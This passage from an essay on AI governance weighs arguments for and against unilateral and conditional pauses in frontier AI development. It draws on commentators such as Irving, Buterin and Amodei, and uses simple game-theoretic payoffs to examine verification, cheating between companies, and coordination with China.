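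Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defends stopping. He argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He grants what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope for a good outcome lies in what people do without one. Though he is unsure, he expects that reasonable calls to stop will improve the odds even without a pause. He also thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm do get attention, and that every advance in AI uses up time the world needs.

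Ben Pace answers Alexander with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too.

Pace and Alexander make different assumptions about how a second racer affects the danger. Ukraine's army protects Ukraine, whereas Pace's militia threatens the country it claims to be saving. In the two-developer example, a sufficiently worried developer does best to stop even if its rival races, but only if a second racer adds to the danger. Otherwise the case for stopping has to rest on persuading others or on a moral rule against taking part.

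Others think a lone pause would make the remaining race more dangerous. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that careful companies have time for monitoring and delays only because they have a lead. If they paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument, since a team with a smaller lead has to give up more safety to stay in front. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he has less reason to accept the drawbacks of a pause. The company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

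Alexander's fallback has a different weakness. As Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarizes the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the safety-minded companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously capable, they pause together and work on making one system safe, then release it just before their competitors catch up. Buterin thinks this is in practice an ordinary plan to win the race.

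Rivals would have trouble telling the two plans apart, because until the critical moment a company that intends to pause behaves just like one that doesn't. The safety-minded companies would also have to trust one another when cheating would bring the greatest advantage and leave the least time to respond. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree. His plan would be more credible if the companies settled the terms and admitted auditors chosen by the others well before they needed to pause.

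### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks that Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop research on making its models more capable and announce that it has done so. The company would move the staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if others didn't pause too. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than finding a definition that suits every company.

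The condition matters most if the rival is in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that one developer stops for the first quarter of a year while its rival races. The rival sees this and chooses whether to stop or to race for the other three quarters. With the payoffs of the two-developer example, it gets the following over those three quarters:

| The rival's choice | Rival with L = 20 | Rival with L = 10 |
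|---|---|---|
| Stop too | 15 | 15 |
| Race while the first developer stays stopped | 12 | 18 |
| Race after the first developer resumes | −3 | 6 |

A rival with L = 20 is in an assurance game. If it believes the first developer has stopped, it does better to stop too, whether or not its racing would end the pause. A rival with L = 10 would exploit a pause that continued regardless, because racing would get it 18 instead of 15. But if racing would end the pause, it would get only 6, so it has a reason to stop. It could still pretend to stop and cheat later, so the first developer would need a way to check.

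The first developer also has to decide whether the attempt is worth the risk. Suppose it has L = 20 and expects its rival to race all year unless somebody moves first. If it races too, it gets −4 for the year. If it stops for a quarter, it gets 13 when the rival follows and −5 when the rival doesn't, so even a 6% chance of being followed is enough to make stopping the better choice. If a failed attempt also left it with a lasting loss of 8, because it never regained its position, it would need a chance of about 35%. Irving's proposal is therefore much more attractive if a company that falls a few months behind can catch up later.

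Companies must also be able to tell whether others have followed. Irving disputes that it is easier to get a company to promise "we will pause if you do" than to get it to pause alone, though Alexander's critics and supporters might agree that it is. To keep the conditional promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and he thinks companies seldom do this. Anthropic's experience with its own danger thresholds supports him, since it had trouble interpreting tests even of its own models.

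Under Irving's pause, the company still faces this problem, but only after it has stopped. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will follow. The rival then announces a pause and releases nothing new. Every rival that had really stopped would do this, but so would half of those still racing in secret. The probability that the rival has stopped therefore rises to only 46%, below the 50% threshold for L = 20. The company resumes, even though nearly half the time the rival would have kept its word. If an evaluator who catches half of secret racers also cleared the rival, the probability would rise to 63% and the pause could continue.

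The company could make the decision easier by announcing in advance what rivals must do to count as following, such as admitting an agreed evaluator by a certain date. Amodei, however, linked any extension of Anthropic's six-week delay to Anthropic's own progress on safety, so its rivals have no reason to think that holding back would prolong it.

### The argument over China

Amodei wants AI development to slow down but considers stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that careful companies can make it safe. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he writes, it would stop building AI. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls, and he takes seriously the difficulty of verifying Chinese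 compliance.

Opponents of a pause often say that China would race ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China both pause, and the opponent keeps answering that China would train faster than ever if only America paused. The supporter does accept as serious the worries that China might refuse to take part, or might agree and then cheat in secret.

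Someone who expects China to refuse an American offer can still favor making it. A refusal would be easy to see, and the United States would lose little from it if the offer took effect only once China accepted. Secret cheating is the stronger objection, because the United States might not find out until it had lost its lead. That risk would justify refusing a pause that nobody could verify, but not refusing to work on verification.

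Whether China would join a slowdown depends largely on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. If they fear a catastrophe about as much as a developer with L = 20 does, evidence of American restraint could persuade them to join. If they are closer to L = 10, they would take advantage of that restraint unless they expected the United States to catch them and respond. An American who thinks China's leaders see no danger at all has good reason to doubt that monitoring alone would be enough.

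Export controls could make an agreement easier to reach in one way and harder in another. In Gan's model, a follower with less computing power takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond to cheating and makes it safer for the leader to slow down. But a pause would preserve the lead that the controls help maintain, so China would have less to gain from joining.

Buterin, who criticizes Alexander's fallback, has some sympathy for Chinese laboratories that let anyone download their models, and for the view that a small group in one country shouldn't control something so important to everyone's prosperity. A pact among safety-minded American companies to stay ahead until AI is safe could look to Chinese officials like a plan to keep China behind. They would have more reason to join if the terms also included benefits for China after the pause, such as a share in the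 resulting technology or an end to some of the controls.
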